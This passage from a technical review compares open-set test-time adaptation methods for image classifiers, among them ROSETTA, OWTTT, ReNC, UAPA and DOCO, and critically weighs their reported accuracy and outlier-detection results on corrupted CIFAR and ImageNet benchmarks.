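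AEO bases its weights on the model it is adapting, so it could develop the same feedback loop that Lee, Lee and Lee observed. There is a hint of this in a longer test on HAC. After ten rounds without a reset, AEO's AUROC had risen from 72.50% to 79.64%, but its accuracy had fallen from 59.53% to 56.81%, barely above the source model. Dong and colleagues describe AEO as robust against accumulating errors because its H-score improved by 7.67 points. Two of the H-score's three parts measure detection, so a gain in detection can easily hide a loss of accuracy.

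### ROSETTA and the trade-off

Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that raising and lowering entropy work against each other. Both act on the same scales and shifts, and since no detector is perfect, each regularly acts on the wrong images. Lowering entropy also lengthens the feature vectors of known-class samples and outliers alike. The logit for class c is

z_c = ‖w_c‖ × ‖a‖ × cos θ_c

where a is the feature vector, w_c is the class's weight vector in the frozen last layer, and θ_c is the angle between them. A model can become more confident by turning a toward the right class or just by making it longer. The second way raises the logits of garbage trucks as readily as those of cars.

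Their method, ROSETTA, keeps the entropy-lowering loss and the batch-average term but drops the entropy-raising term. It adds two losses instead.

The angular loss is one minus the cosine similarity between an accepted image's feature vector and the prototype of its predicted class. It depends only on direction, so lengthening the vector doesn't reduce it. Each prototype starts as the last layer's weight vector for its class, and after each batch it moves 0.5% of the way toward the average features of the accepted images in that class. If the model mistakes a car for a truck, the loss pulls the car's feature vector toward the truck prototype.

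The feature-norm loss is the sum of the absolute values of a flagged image's features, and the update shrinks it. Smaller features mean smaller logits, so ROSETTA still makes the model less certain about flagged images. This has two plausible advantages over raising entropy directly. The model may become less confident about wrongly flagged cars without changing their predicted class, although the loss doesn't shrink all features in exact proportion. The loss also keeps shrinking the features when the model is nearly certain, whereas the entropy gradient fades.

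The results below use Tent as the base, with SVHN-C outliers for the two CIFAR benchmarks and ImageNet-O-C for the others. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| | BN Stats | UniEnt+ | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 84.20 / 80.40 | 84.03 / 93.18 | 84.34 / 93.75 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 57.16 / 72.45 | 58.58 / 91.39 | 59.39 / 91.54 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 37.00 / 61.06 | 37.31 / 63.83 | 37.32 / 64.01 |
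| ImageNet-C | 43.57 / 55.89 | 46.87 / 55.86 | 48.01 / 57.35 |

ROSETTA leads in every row, usually by very little. On CIFAR-100-C, its AUROC is 91.54%, which is 0.15 points above UniEnt+. But the ablation in the same paper reports 91.80% for ROSETTA on that dataset, and this difference of 0.26 points is larger than the lead.

With other base methods, the advantage is less consistent. With EATA, ROSETTA's clearest accuracy gain over UniEnt+ is 2.05 points on CIFAR-100-C, but it loses 0.92 points on ImageNet-C. With OSTTA, it is more accurate than UniEnt+ on both CIFAR benchmarks but has a lower AUROC (96.12% against 97.38% on CIFAR-10-C, and 93.06% against 95.42% on CIFAR-100-C), which is the trade-off the method is meant to remove. On TinyImageNet-C with OSTTA, ROSETTA's AUROC of 62.30% is below the 62.69% that Gao and colleagues originally reported for UniEnt. Zhao and colleagues list UniEnt's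 AUROC as 62.29%, which looks like a copying error because the other three metrics match the original.

The ablation also shows that the conflict remains. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the angular loss raised accuracy from 85.04% to 85.66% and AUROC from 81.80% to 85.63%. Adding the feature-norm loss raised AUROC to 93.75% but cut accuracy to 84.34%. This second loss lowered accuracy in all four combinations of base method and CIFAR benchmark, by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. UniEnt's entropy-raising term had lowered it by 0.7 points with Tent on CIFAR-10-C. ROSETTA comes out slightly ahead because the accuracy gained from the angular loss helps offset the drop.

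Zhao and colleagues offer another test as evidence that the conflict is gone. As they increased the weight on the outlier losses, accuracy declined for UniEnt and UniEnt+ but held steady for ROSETTA. But they apparently scaled ROSETTA's two new losses together. The angular loss raises accuracy and the feature-norm loss lowers it, so accuracy could have held steady because the two effects cancelled.

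Without outliers, ROSETTA does less harm than UniEnt. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.99%, compared with 44.48% for UniEnt and 45.93% for plain Tent, but on CIFAR-10-C it was still 1.8 points below Tent. The two losses also helped when Zhao and colleagues added them to AEO. AUROC rose by about three points in each of four transfers between people, animals and cartoons, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. On driving scenes in fog, darkness, rain and snow, the gains over Tent were at most 0.25 points of intersection-over-union.

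None of these changes makes outlier detection reliable on the larger image benchmarks. On TinyImageNet-C, ROSETTA's AUROC is 64.01%, only three points above that of BN Stats, and it accepts 88.53% of the outliers when it accepts 95% of the known-class samples. This may be partly because ROSETTA relies on outliers having smaller features than known-class samples, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the reverse at the start of adaptation and couldn't explain it. When they used feature size as the outlier score on TinyImageNet-C, AUROC was 48.25% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the run, and 71.07% on JPEG compression, the last. Some of that rise comes from the corruptions themselves, since the model also classifies JPEG images more accurately, but feature size still gives the early batches little protection because it is initially slightly worse than chance at detecting outliers.

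## Prototypes, prompts and sigmoid outputs as alternatives

Tent, STAMP, UniEnt and ROSETTA adapt a model by changing the entropy of its softmax predictions. Other methods rely less on that entropy and instead compare features with class prototypes, adapt a small prompt added to the input, or replace softmax with sigmoid outputs.

### OWTTT and prototypes for outliers

OWTTT is the open-world method that Li and colleagues published in 2023. Besides the model, it needs a prototype for every known class and the mean and covariance of the source features, all computed before deployment. For each batch, it takes the following steps.

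1. Give each image an outlier score, which is one minus its highest cosine similarity to a known-class prototype.
2. Try thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and keep the one that splits recent scores into the two most compact groups. Reject the images above it.
3. Find images that are far from every prototype, including any outlier prototypes already stored, and store their features as new outlier prototypes. The store holds 100, and new entries displace the oldest.
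4. Pull each feature toward its nearest prototype and away from competing ones, leaving out the half of the batch whose scores are closest to the threshold.
5. Move the mean and covariance of the accepted features toward those of the source features.

With outlier prototypes, the model can match an image of a house number to something other than "car" or "ship". But pulling images toward the nearest prototype also reinforces the model's mistakes, as ROSETTA's angular loss does.

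The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C with as many outliers as known-class samples. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of outliers rejected. Accuracy is stricter here than usual because rejecting a known-class sample counts as an error. Every row uses OWTTT's detector.

| | SVHN outliers | CIFAR-100-C outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60.9 / 86.4 | 52.7 / 74.2 |
| BN Stats | 79.2 / 94.7 | 68.4 / 81.4 |
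| Tent | 66.7 / 82.5 | 64.8 / 76.4 |
| OWTTT without alignment | 65.3 / 95.0 | 52.6 / 78.9 |
| Alignment alone | 78.1 / 88.0 | 70.5 / 78.7 |
| Full OWTTT | 85.0 / 87.9 | 74.1 / 84.6 |

OWTTT is the most accurate method with both kinds of outliers. However, BN Stats rejects more outliers when they are house numbers, and the two methods' harmonic means of accuracy and outlier rejection are almost the same (86.4% and 86.3%). OWTTT's advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100-C, where its harmonic mean is 79.0% against 74.4%.

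Most of the accuracy depends on aligning the features with the source statistics. Without that step, accuracy using the prototypes is about 20 points lower with either kind of outlier.

### Why OWTTT collapsed on ImageNet-C

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, OWTTT reached 9.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C with Places365-C outliers. ImageNet-C's thousand classes can't fully explain this result, because Li and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-50, measured OWTTT's accuracy on the same benchmark at between 38.6% and 41.4%, even though they counted rejected known-class samples as errors. In their tests, OWTTT rejected at least 93% of the outliers.

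Batch size probably matters little too. Yu and colleagues used batches of 64 with 20% outliers, leaving about 51 known-class samples for estimating the feature statistics, and Li and colleagues used batches of 128 with 50% outliers, leaving 64.

Tuning is a more plausible cause. OWTTT updates the whole feature extractor, whereas Tent updates only scales and shifts, so too high a learning rate can do much more damage. Li and colleagues set the rate to 0.001 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.000025 for ImageNet-C, a fortyfold difference. Yu and colleagues tuned their own settings on Noise outliers, which are random patterns that a prototype detector can easily reject, so those settings may be too aggressive for scenes.

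The choice of outliers may also have contributed. For ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues used random noise, handwritten digits and house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Corrupted photographs of kitchens and streets would be harder to reject, and any that weren't rejected would affect both the prototypes and the alignment. A run on Places365-C with Li and colleagues' original settings would help separate these causes.

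OWTTT also scored low in a later rerun by Lin and colleagues, but for a different reason. Their setting allows no source statistics, so they removed the alignment step and replaced the source prototypes with the last layer's weights. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was between 9.8% and 16.5%, within about 0.2 points of BN Stats in the same tests. This stripped-down version did almost nothing beyond updating the normalization statistics, so its scores are no evidence that the full method collapses.

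### Prototypes from the last layer

Lin and colleagues' own method, ReNC, works without source statistics. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. Each class's features gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean. If this holds, the weight vectors can serve as prototypes, as they do in UniEnt.

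ReNC scores and splits each batch much as OWTTT does, but it leaves suspected outliers out of the loss and stores no prototypes for them. The loss on the remaining images lowers the entropy of each prediction, spreads the average prediction over the classes, and reduces the squared distance between each feature and its nearest prototype.

The prototypes also move, so that they can follow features that snow or noise has shifted. If n of the N accepted features are nearest to a class's prototype c, and their mean is c̄, the new prototype is

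c′ = κc + (1 − κ)c̄, where κ = ρ / (ρ + ηn/N)

The constants ρ and η control how fast the prototypes move. If the two constants are equal, a class with a tenth of the accepted features moves 9% of the way toward its new mean, and a class with no features stays where it is. This matters on ImageNet-C because one batch contains only a small fraction of the thousand classes.

On ImageNet-C, with equal numbers of known-class samples and outliers, ReNC reached 35.6% to 37.0% accuracy and rejected at least 97.9% of the outliers. The source model reached at most 11.8% accuracy. As in the OWTTT experiments, the outliers were random noise, handwritten digits and house numbers, and known-class samples that were rejected counted as errors.

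Entropy minimization contributed very little to this. On ImageNet-C with house numbers, the harmonic mean of accuracy and outlier rejection was 36.6% with the entropy term alone, 52.5% with only the distance term and moving prototypes, and 53.4% with all the parts together. Adding just the entropy term to the moving prototypes lowered the result slightly, to 51.5%.

The neural-collapse explanation is less convincing than these results. Lin and colleagues measure how well the last layer's weights line up with the class means, using a distance that is 0 under perfect collapse and about 1.41 if the two are unrelated. The distance is 0.25 for their CIFAR-10 model but 1.20 for their ImageNet model, which they still describe as collapsed. With a thousand classes, many small mismatches can add up to a large distance, so the weights may still be useful prototypes. But by their measure of spread,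 the features of each ImageNet-C class were also more spread out after adaptation with ReNC than in the source model, even though accuracy tripled.

ReNC's lead over other methods may be overstated as well. On ImageNet-C with house numbers, Tent with the same kind of filter had a harmonic mean of 28.3%, while ReNC's entropy term alone had 36.6%. Both lower the entropy of accepted images, so other settings must account for the gap. On 17 of the 19 dataset pairs that both papers test, the full OWTTT did better in its original paper than ReNC does. The source models differ, so this comparison can't show exactly how much ReNC loses by working without source statistics.

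### Adding evidence to the prototype score

UAPA, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps UniEnt's three entropy terms but changes the filter and adds losses on the features. Its filter combines two scores:

S = λS_proto + (1 − λ)S_unc

S_proto is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the frozen source model's features and a last-layer weight vector. S_unc comes from the adapting model's logits, which UAPA treats as amounts of evidence for each class:

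α_c = log(1 + exp(z_c)) + 1, and U = C / Σ_c α_c

U is close to 1 when the model has little evidence for any class. It is 0.42 for the logits (2, 1, 0) and almost exactly 1 for (−8, −9, −10), although softmax gives both the same probabilities. UAPA rescales U within each batch to get S_unc, then compares S with a fixed threshold.

UAPA also uses the accepted features to update its class prototypes. It groups the features by predicted class and, after every ten batches that contain accepted images, moves each prototype toward the average of its group. One loss pulls accepted features toward the prototype of their predicted class, and another pushes suspected outliers away from the prototype they resemble most.

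In a continual run on CIFAR-10-C with a 50% share of SVHN-C outliers, UAPA with Tent reached 84.53% accuracy and 96.18% AUROC. UniEnt reached 84.34% and 92.15%. The two differed more in FPR95, which was 13.57% for UAPA and 37.25% for UniEnt. On CIFAR-100-C, UAPA had 60.14% accuracy and 93.26% AUROC.

Little of the gain in AUROC comes from the new filter. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with a UniEnt-style mixture model and kept the other parts, AUROC was still 95.67% on CIFAR-10-C and 92.30% on CIFAR-100-C. The new filter improved FPR95 more, lowering it by 4.6 and 6.1 points. Removing the prototype losses instead cut AUROC to 93.28% and 89.58%, so these losses contribute more to AUROC than the filter does.

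UAPA's lead over ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C depends on which result for ROSETTA is used. Hu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.06% for ROSETTA, which puts UAPA 11 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues, who developed ROSETTA, had reported 93.75% with the same outliers and outlier share, which would reduce the lead to 2.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the setup, since Hu and colleagues used batches of 100 and a single random seed.

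The advantage shrinks when the outliers resemble the known classes. With a fifth of the CIFAR classes held out as outliers, UAPA's AUROC was 64.30%, only 2.2 points above BN Stats, and its FPR95 was 88.03%. On TinyImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C outliers, its AUROC was 67.47% with a ResNet-50 and 52.87% with a vision transformer, barely better than chance. Hu and colleagues set the filter threshold to 0.65 for the ResNet-50 and 0.9 for the vision transformer.

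### Adapting a prompt and keeping the network fixed

Among the prototype and prompt methods from 2026, only *Back to Source* (2026) has results on Places365-C and Textures-C. Its method, DOCO, works with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. DOCO adds eight learnable vectors, called a prompt, and updates only those. Bad updates can therefore damage the prompt but not the network's own parameters.

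Before deployment, DOCO records the mean and standard deviation of the features from 300 source images. It starts with a longer round of 50 prompt updates on the first batch, then processes each batch as follows.

1. Compute the features with the current prompt and measure each image's distance from the known-class prototypes.
2. Split the distances into two groups with k-means, and treat the more distant group as suspected outliers.
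3. Predict classes for the other images with the current prompt.
4. Use those same images to update the prompt once, so that their feature statistics move closer to the source statistics. A second term discourages the prompt from changing how similar the images are to one another.
5. Predict the suspected outliers with the updated prompt.

The aim is to remove the effect of the snow or noise without teaching the model anything about which class an image belongs to. The update uses no entropy or predicted labels, so it doesn't directly push a garbage truck toward "road", even if the filter misses the truck. The truck would still distort the feature statistics. Suspected outliers also benefit from the correction, which may make their unfamiliar shapes easier to detect.

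The table gives accuracy, then AUROC, on ImageNet-C. DPCore is an earlier method that also adapts prompts. The source model is more accurate than the ResNet-50 in Yu and colleagues' experiments (49.8% against 18.2%), so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

| | Places365-C, 20% share | Textures-C, 20% share | Places365-C, 40% share | Textures-C, 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.8 / 67.0 | 49.8 / 70.8 | 49.8 / 66.9 | 49.8 / 70.9 |
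| Tent | 56.9 / 61.8 | 31.2 / 50.7 | 26.1 / 51.8 | 6.0 / 53.1 |
| STAMP | 51.6 / 71.6 | 51.3 / 71.6 | 52.0 / 72.5 | 51.9 / 75.0 |
| UniEnt | 59.1 / 73.9 | 59.5 / 82.1 | 57.6 / 72.7 | 56.6 / 81.1 |
| DPCore | 58.4 / 79.7 | 58.4 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 77.3 | 58.7 / 82.5 |
| DOCO | 62.1 / 78.4 | 61.8 / 83.6 | 62.4 / 80.1 | 62.1 / 84.6 |

DOCO has the best accuracy in every column, but DPCore detects unfamiliar scenes slightly better at the 20% share. Much of the improvement over Tent and STAMP may therefore come from adapting a prompt rather than from DOCO's particular loss. As the outlier share grows from 10% to 50%, DOCO's AUROC, averaged over six outlier datasets, rises from 79.8% to 82.7%, while DPCore's falls from 79.3% to 76.2%. DOCO may improve because k-means splits a batch more cleanly when the two groups are similar in size.

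DOCO's AUROC still depends heavily on the kind of outlier. At a 20% share of outliers, it is 94.0% with iNaturalist-C, a set of corrupted nature photographs, and 75.2% with NINCO-C, whose original images Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked individually for ImageNet objects. With SSB-Hard-C, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet classes, it is 64.7%, slightly below Tent's 65.5%.

DOCO takes about twice as long as Tent on ImageNet-C and uses about 60% more memory. It also performs poorly on harsher distortions. On LAION-C, which distorts images with mosaics, stickers and similar patterns, its H-score at severity 3 was 32.7%, still better than DPCore's 30.3%.

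### Replacing softmax with a sigmoid

Li and Shelhamer instead replace softmax with a sigmoid for each class, q_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c)). In effect, the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class.

This also changes what an entropy update does. Li and Shelhamer describe their loss as sigmoid cross-entropy. If the model's own outputs serve as the targets, the loss adds up one entropy per class, h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), whose gradient is

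∂h/∂z = −z q(1 − q)

Gradient descent then raises positive logits and lowers negative ones. Suppose a garbage truck has a logit of −1 for road and −3 for car. In a two-class softmax, road has a probability of 0.88, and Tent raises it further. With sigmoids, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.05, and the update lowers both, which moves the prediction further toward neither class. The same update can hurt known classes, because a car in heavy snow may also have only negative logits. And if an outlier has a positive logit, the update still raises the probability of the wrong class.

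Detection clearly improves on CIFAR-10-C with 50% SVHN-C outliers. The last two columns give mixed accuracy with each kind of outlier score.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Mixed accuracy, top probability | Mixed accuracy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.26 | 70.02 | 62.02 | 64.99 |
| Tent, sigmoid | 85.08 | 83.01 | 74.78 | 61.41 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 80.91 | 69.38 | 72.29 |
| SAR, sigmoid | 84.92 | 83.41 | 71.32 | 72.74 |
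| UniEnt | 84.64 | 87.22 | 77.46 | 77.38 |

Replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs raises Tent's AUROC by 13 points and lowers its accuracy by only 0.18. Part of the gain is present before adaptation, when the source model has an AUROC of 80.63% with sigmoids and 77.89% with softmax. The larger part arises during adaptation, which lowers AUROC by 7.9 points with softmax but raises it by 2.4 with sigmoids, as the gradient would suggest.

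The outlier score has to suit sigmoid outputs. If all ten sigmoid probabilities are 0.001, the usual entropy formula, −Σ_c q_c log q_c, gives 0.07. If one of them is 0.95 and the others stay at 0.001, it gives 0.11. Lower entropy is supposed to indicate a more familiar image, so this score rates the image that matches no class as more familiar than the one the model recognizes. This is probably why Tent's mixed accuracy improves by almost 13 points when the outlier score is the top probability but falls by 3.6 points when it is entropy.

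The sigmoid version isn't purely a test-time method, because Li and Shelhamer first retrain the last layer on the source data. Retraining leaves accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 93.90% versus 93.91%. They report that switching to the sigmoid without retraining lowered accuracy to 89.28%. That drop is odd, because a sigmoid preserves the order of the logits, so it can't change which class scores highest. The drop would make sense if an image counted as an error whenever no class reached some minimum probability, such as 0.5.

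Once the developer has retrained the layer, the change barely affects running time or memory use. Tent takes about 175 milliseconds per batch on ImageNet-C with either output, and memory use rises by less than 2%. UniEnt still detects outliers better on CIFAR-10-C, but Li and Shelhamer tried the sigmoid only with Tent and SAR, not with UniEnt, and the two might work well together.

### Classes described in words

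Vision-language models compare an image with written class names. CLIP, a widely used example, learned from captioned images. An operator can add a class such as "garbage truck" by typing its name, without retraining the model. The operator can also add descriptions of things to reject, and an image that matches one of those better than any known class counts as an outlier. This method can still miss objects that nobody thought to describe.

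Lin and colleagues tested one such system on ImageNet-R. They combined C-TPT, which tunes CLIP's text input during deployment, with a separate ResNet-50 to detect outliers. With house numbers as the outliers, the harmonic mean of accuracy and outlier rejection was 40.4%, compared with 55.8% for ReNC. This result is little evidence of how well text descriptions detect outliers, since the ResNet-50 did the detecting.

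Scores from these models can't be compared directly with those of small image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 model isn't trained on house numbers, but CLIP's training data probably includes many of them, along with cartoons and snowy streets. An outlier for CLIP is an object missing from the operator's list of class names, and it may be common in CLIP's training data.

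## How far the results depend on the test conditions

A method's results can change when researchers choose different outliers, mix in more of them, or stop resetting the model. The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark by Li and Shelhamer, who varied the kind and share of outliers, the order of arrival, and the normalization layer. They reset the model before each corruption on CIFAR-10-C but never on ImageNet-C, so measuring the effect of resets requires comparing their results with those in other papers.

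### Similarity to the known classes

An unfamiliar animal should be harder to distinguish from known animals than a house number. Li and Shelhamer tested this on CIFAR-10-C by filling half of each batch with either near outliers from CIFAR-100-C or far outliers from SVHN-C.

| Method | Accuracy, no outliers | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, SVHN-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC, SVHN-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
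| Source | 81.74 | 81.74 | 81.74 | 77.61 | 77.89 |
| Tent | 87.93 | 87.23 | 85.27 | 77.02 | 70.02 |
| OSTTA | 87.69 | 86.71 | 85.11 | 77.61 | 74.48 |
| SoTTA | 87.68 | 86.87 | 86.26 | 77.65 | 68.13 |
| SAR | 86.50 | 86.93 | 85.49 | 80.25 | 80.91 |
| UniEnt | 83.84 | 85.61 | 84.65 | 81.50 | 87.22 |

Near outliers did less harm to known-class accuracy. Tent lost 0.7 points with near outliers and 2.7 with house numbers. SAR and UniEnt were more accurate with near outliers than with none. Li and Shelhamer suggest that what the model learns from similar objects carries over to the known classes. A noisy photograph of a camel, for example, could help the model adjust to noise in photographs of horses. But adding the outliers doubled the stream from 50 batches per corruption to 100, and the additional updates could also have helped.

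In Li and Shelhamer's detection results, Tent and SoTTA reject a larger share of near outliers than of far ones, although they write that every method does the opposite. At the entropy threshold with the best mixed accuracy, Tent rejects 63.9% of the CIFAR-100-C images (near) and 59.8% of the house numbers (far), while SoTTA rejects 63.5% and 44.0%. UniEnt does fit their description, rejecting 84.6% and 89.5%.

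Before adaptation, the source model detects the two outlier sets, house numbers and CIFAR-100-C, about equally well, with an AUROC of 77.6% on one and 77.9% on the other. During adaptation, Tent loses 7.9 points of AUROC on house numbers but only 0.6 on CIFAR-100-C, while UniEnt gains 9.3 points on house numbers and 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C. House numbers look much alike, so an update probably moves all of them in the same direction, toward more confidence with Tent and less with UniEnt.

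Yu and colleagues ran a stricter test of similarity in 2024, using held-out CIFAR classes as outliers. The table shows these results beside the average AUROC on their four separate outlier datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, held-out classes: accuracy / AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, separate datasets: AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, held-out classes: accuracy / AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, separate datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
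| Source | 60.6 / 61.5 | 66.3 | 37.1 / 60.6 | 52.0 |
| BN Stats | 79.4 / 66.9 | 74.0 | 55.5 / 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Tent | 80.1 / 65.9 | 57.9 | 60.4 / 65.6 | 66.8 |
| EATA | 81.5 / 67.9 | 74.1 | 61.3 / 67.4 | 77.4 |
| SAR | 82.3 / 66.0 | 74.0 | 63.4 / 69.1 | 74.9 |
| CoTTA | 81.8 / 65.4 | 75.1 | 57.1 / 66.3 | 75.4 |
| SoTTA | 82.7 / 62.7 | 68.8 | 61.4 / 68.2 | 65.7 |
| STAMP | 85.0 / 69.4 | 80.9 | 66.0 / 71.2 | 84.7 |

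With held-out classes, no method exceeds an AUROC of 69.4% on CIFAR-10-C or 71.2% on CIFAR-100-C. The gaps between methods also shrink. STAMP leads BN Stats by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 6.9 on the separate datasets, and Tent trails BN Stats by 1.0 point instead of 16.1.

Yu and colleagues don't name the classes they held out, although the choice could affect the results a lot. Detection should be much harder if cats are the outliers and dogs are a known class than if airplanes are the outliers. The version of the paper could also affect comparisons of STAMP's AUROC across papers, since Yu and colleagues revised it in August 2024, five weeks after first posting it, because of a bug in how they calculated STAMP's outlier score.

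On ImageNet-C, Li and Shelhamer again found that near outliers reduced accuracy less than far ones. OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.6% without outliers to 38.3% with near outliers (ImageNet-O-C) and 35.2% with far outliers (Textures-C). UniEnt's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 35.5% and 34.4%, respectively.

Yu and colleagues' 2024 results don't fit this pattern. Their scenes from Places365-C often contain ImageNet objects, so they should count as nearer to ImageNet than textures do, yet Tent was less accurate with scenes (34.9%) than with textures (39.0%). No other method was more accurate with scenes than with textures either. Textures were also harder to detect, with an AUROC of 71.9% for STAMP, compared with 77.7% for scenes. How similar two datasets look to a person is evidently a poor guide to how much one will harm a model trained on the other.

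### Outlier share

The main experiments fix the share of outliers at 20% or 50%, but a real stream may contain one outlier in a thousand images or mostly outliers. Yu and colleagues tested STAMP on CIFAR-100-C with different shares of outliers and reported these H-scores.

| Outliers | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share | 33% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN-C | 69.2 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
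| LSUN-C | 70.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 68.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 67.8 |

All the changes are within 2.5 points, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. The best results are at 20%, the share used in their other experiments, so the settings may be tuned to that share.

A small change in H-score can also reflect a larger change in detection. STAMP's H-score of 71.9% with LSUN-C at a 20% share combines 63.7% accuracy with 82.6% AUROC. If accuracy stayed the same at a 50% share, an H-score of 69.5% would mean that AUROC had fallen to about 76.5%, six points lower. The test also omits Noise, the outlier set that lowered the accuracy of BN Stats most, and doesn't compare STAMP with any other method.

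Gao and colleagues compared several methods in their 2024 ratio test, also on CIFAR-100-C. They varied the number of outliers per known-class sample from 0.2 to 1.0 and measured OSCR. The column headings below give these ratios as outlier shares.

| Method | 16.7% | 28.6% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40.00 | 40.03 | 39.98 | 39.92 | 39.87 |
| BN Stats | 49.91 | 49.55 | 48.92 | 47.97 | 47.10 |
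| Tent | 47.68 | 44.12 | 44.06 | 42.90 | 42.16 |
| UniEnt | 56.84 | 57.48 | 57.13 | 56.77 | 56.26 |
| UniEnt+ | 57.15 | 57.59 | 57.24 | 56.88 | 56.33 |

BN Stats loses 2.8 points between the lowest and highest shares of outliers, and Tent loses 5.5. About half of Tent's decline could therefore come from the normalization statistics and the rest from the entropy updates. Tent already trails BN Stats by 2.2 points when one image in six is an outlier, but the test doesn't show whether it would also trail with 1% or 5% outliers.

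Raising the share of outliers may also lengthen the test stream. If all 10,000 known-class samples stay in the stream, each corruption takes 60 batches of 200 at the lowest share and 100 at the highest. The model never resets, so Tent would then make two-thirds more updates at the highest share. Some of its decline may come from the longer run.

The performance of UniEnt and UniEnt+ changes little with the share of outliers in the stream, and it is best at a share of 28.6% rather than at the lowest share tested. This is consistent with their weak performance on streams without outliers.

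Li and Shelhamer tested higher shares of outliers on ImageNet-C, using ImageNet-O-C as the outliers. The source model has 18.2% accuracy and 43.5% AUROC at every share.

| Method | Accuracy, no outliers | 25% share | 50% share | 75% share | AUROC at 25% / 50% / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 45.2 / 42.7 / 39.2 |
| SoTTA | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 47.0 / 47.1 / 42.2 |
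| SAR, batch normalization | 31.7 | 29.6 | 26.3 | 18.4 | 41.4 / 41.0 / 43.8 |
| OSTTA | 40.6 | 40.1 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 43.8 / 43.0 / 41.9 |
| UniEnt | 37.3 | 36.7 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 47.2 / 50.1 / 53.6 |
| UniEnt+ | 37.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 46.0 / 47.1 / 48.1 |

Accuracy falls for every method as the share of outliers rises. For OSTTA and UniEnt, the loss is roughly proportional to the number of outliers per known-class sample, which is one-third, one and three in the three columns. UniEnt loses 0.6, 1.8 and 4.9 points, and OSTTA loses 0.5, 2.3 and 5.6, or about two points for each additional outlier per known-class sample. Both methods would therefore lose very little accuracy on a stream with few outliers.

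SAR's row is less reliable. Li and Shelhamer report 26.3% for SAR in this comparison but 31.0% in their comparison of near and far outliers, although the network, the outliers and their 50% share are the same. The figures for the other batch-normalized methods match across the two comparisons, so the two SAR runs probably used different settings.

UniEnt detects outliers better as their share rises, although Li and Shelhamer conclude that all the detection metrics get worse. Its AUROC rises from 47.2% to 53.6%, and its FPR95 improves from 96.9% to 92.6%. Repetition could explain part of that gain. In a full run, each ImageNet-O image would appear about 8 times per corruption at a 25% share and 75 times at a 75% share, which gives UniEnt many more chances to learn those images.

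Most of the AUROC values are below 50%, so this test can show little about how adaptation damages detection. The values are low partly because ImageNet-O was built by selecting images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified with high confidence. Li and Shelhamer also use a ResNet-50, which was already worse than chance on these outliers before adaptation.

### Outliers that arrive in bursts

In another experiment, Li and Shelhamer kept outliers and known-class samples in separate batches, with one, two or three outlier batches after each known-class batch. Accuracy and detection declined only slightly as the number of outlier batches increased. They conclude that the methods are highly sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to batches that contain only outliers.

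However, their comparison uses mixed streams with 25% to 75% outliers but burst streams with 50% (one outlier batch per known-class batch) to 75% (three per known-class batch). A fair comparison needs the same total share of outliers in both, so the table below compares them at 75%.

| Method | Accuracy, mixed | Accuracy, bursts | AUROC, mixed | AUROC, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4.0 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 34.5 |
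| SoTTA | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| OSTTA | 35.0 | 35.1 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| UniEnt | 32.4 | 32.5 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| UniEnt+ | 34.5 | 34.8 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| SAR, batch normalization | 18.4 | 19.2 | 43.8 | 36.7 |
| SAR, group normalization | 28.7 | 31.4 | 52.9 | 47.6 |

For every method except SAR, accuracy differs by less than a point between mixed batches and bursts, and by at most half a point when the share of outliers is 50%. When the share rises from 50% to 75%, UniEnt loses 3.1 points in mixed batches and 3.2 in bursts. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the total number of outliers and very little on how they arrive.

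For Tent, the gradient helps explain why. Let g_K be the average gradient for known-class samples and g_O the average for outliers. Four mixed batches with a 75% share contribute

4 × (¼ g_K + ¾ g_O) = g_K + 3g_O

One known-class batch followed by three outlier batches also contributes g_K + 3g_O. If the steps are small and the gradients change little between them, the outliers move the parameters equally far in both cases.

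The two arrangements still differ in their normalization statistics, because outliers distort the statistics used for known-class samples only when both are in the same batch. The nearly equal accuracies suggest that this distortion does little harm with these outliers. OSTTA and UniEnt are better evidence for this than Tent, because their accuracy stays well above the source model's, while Tent had already collapsed.

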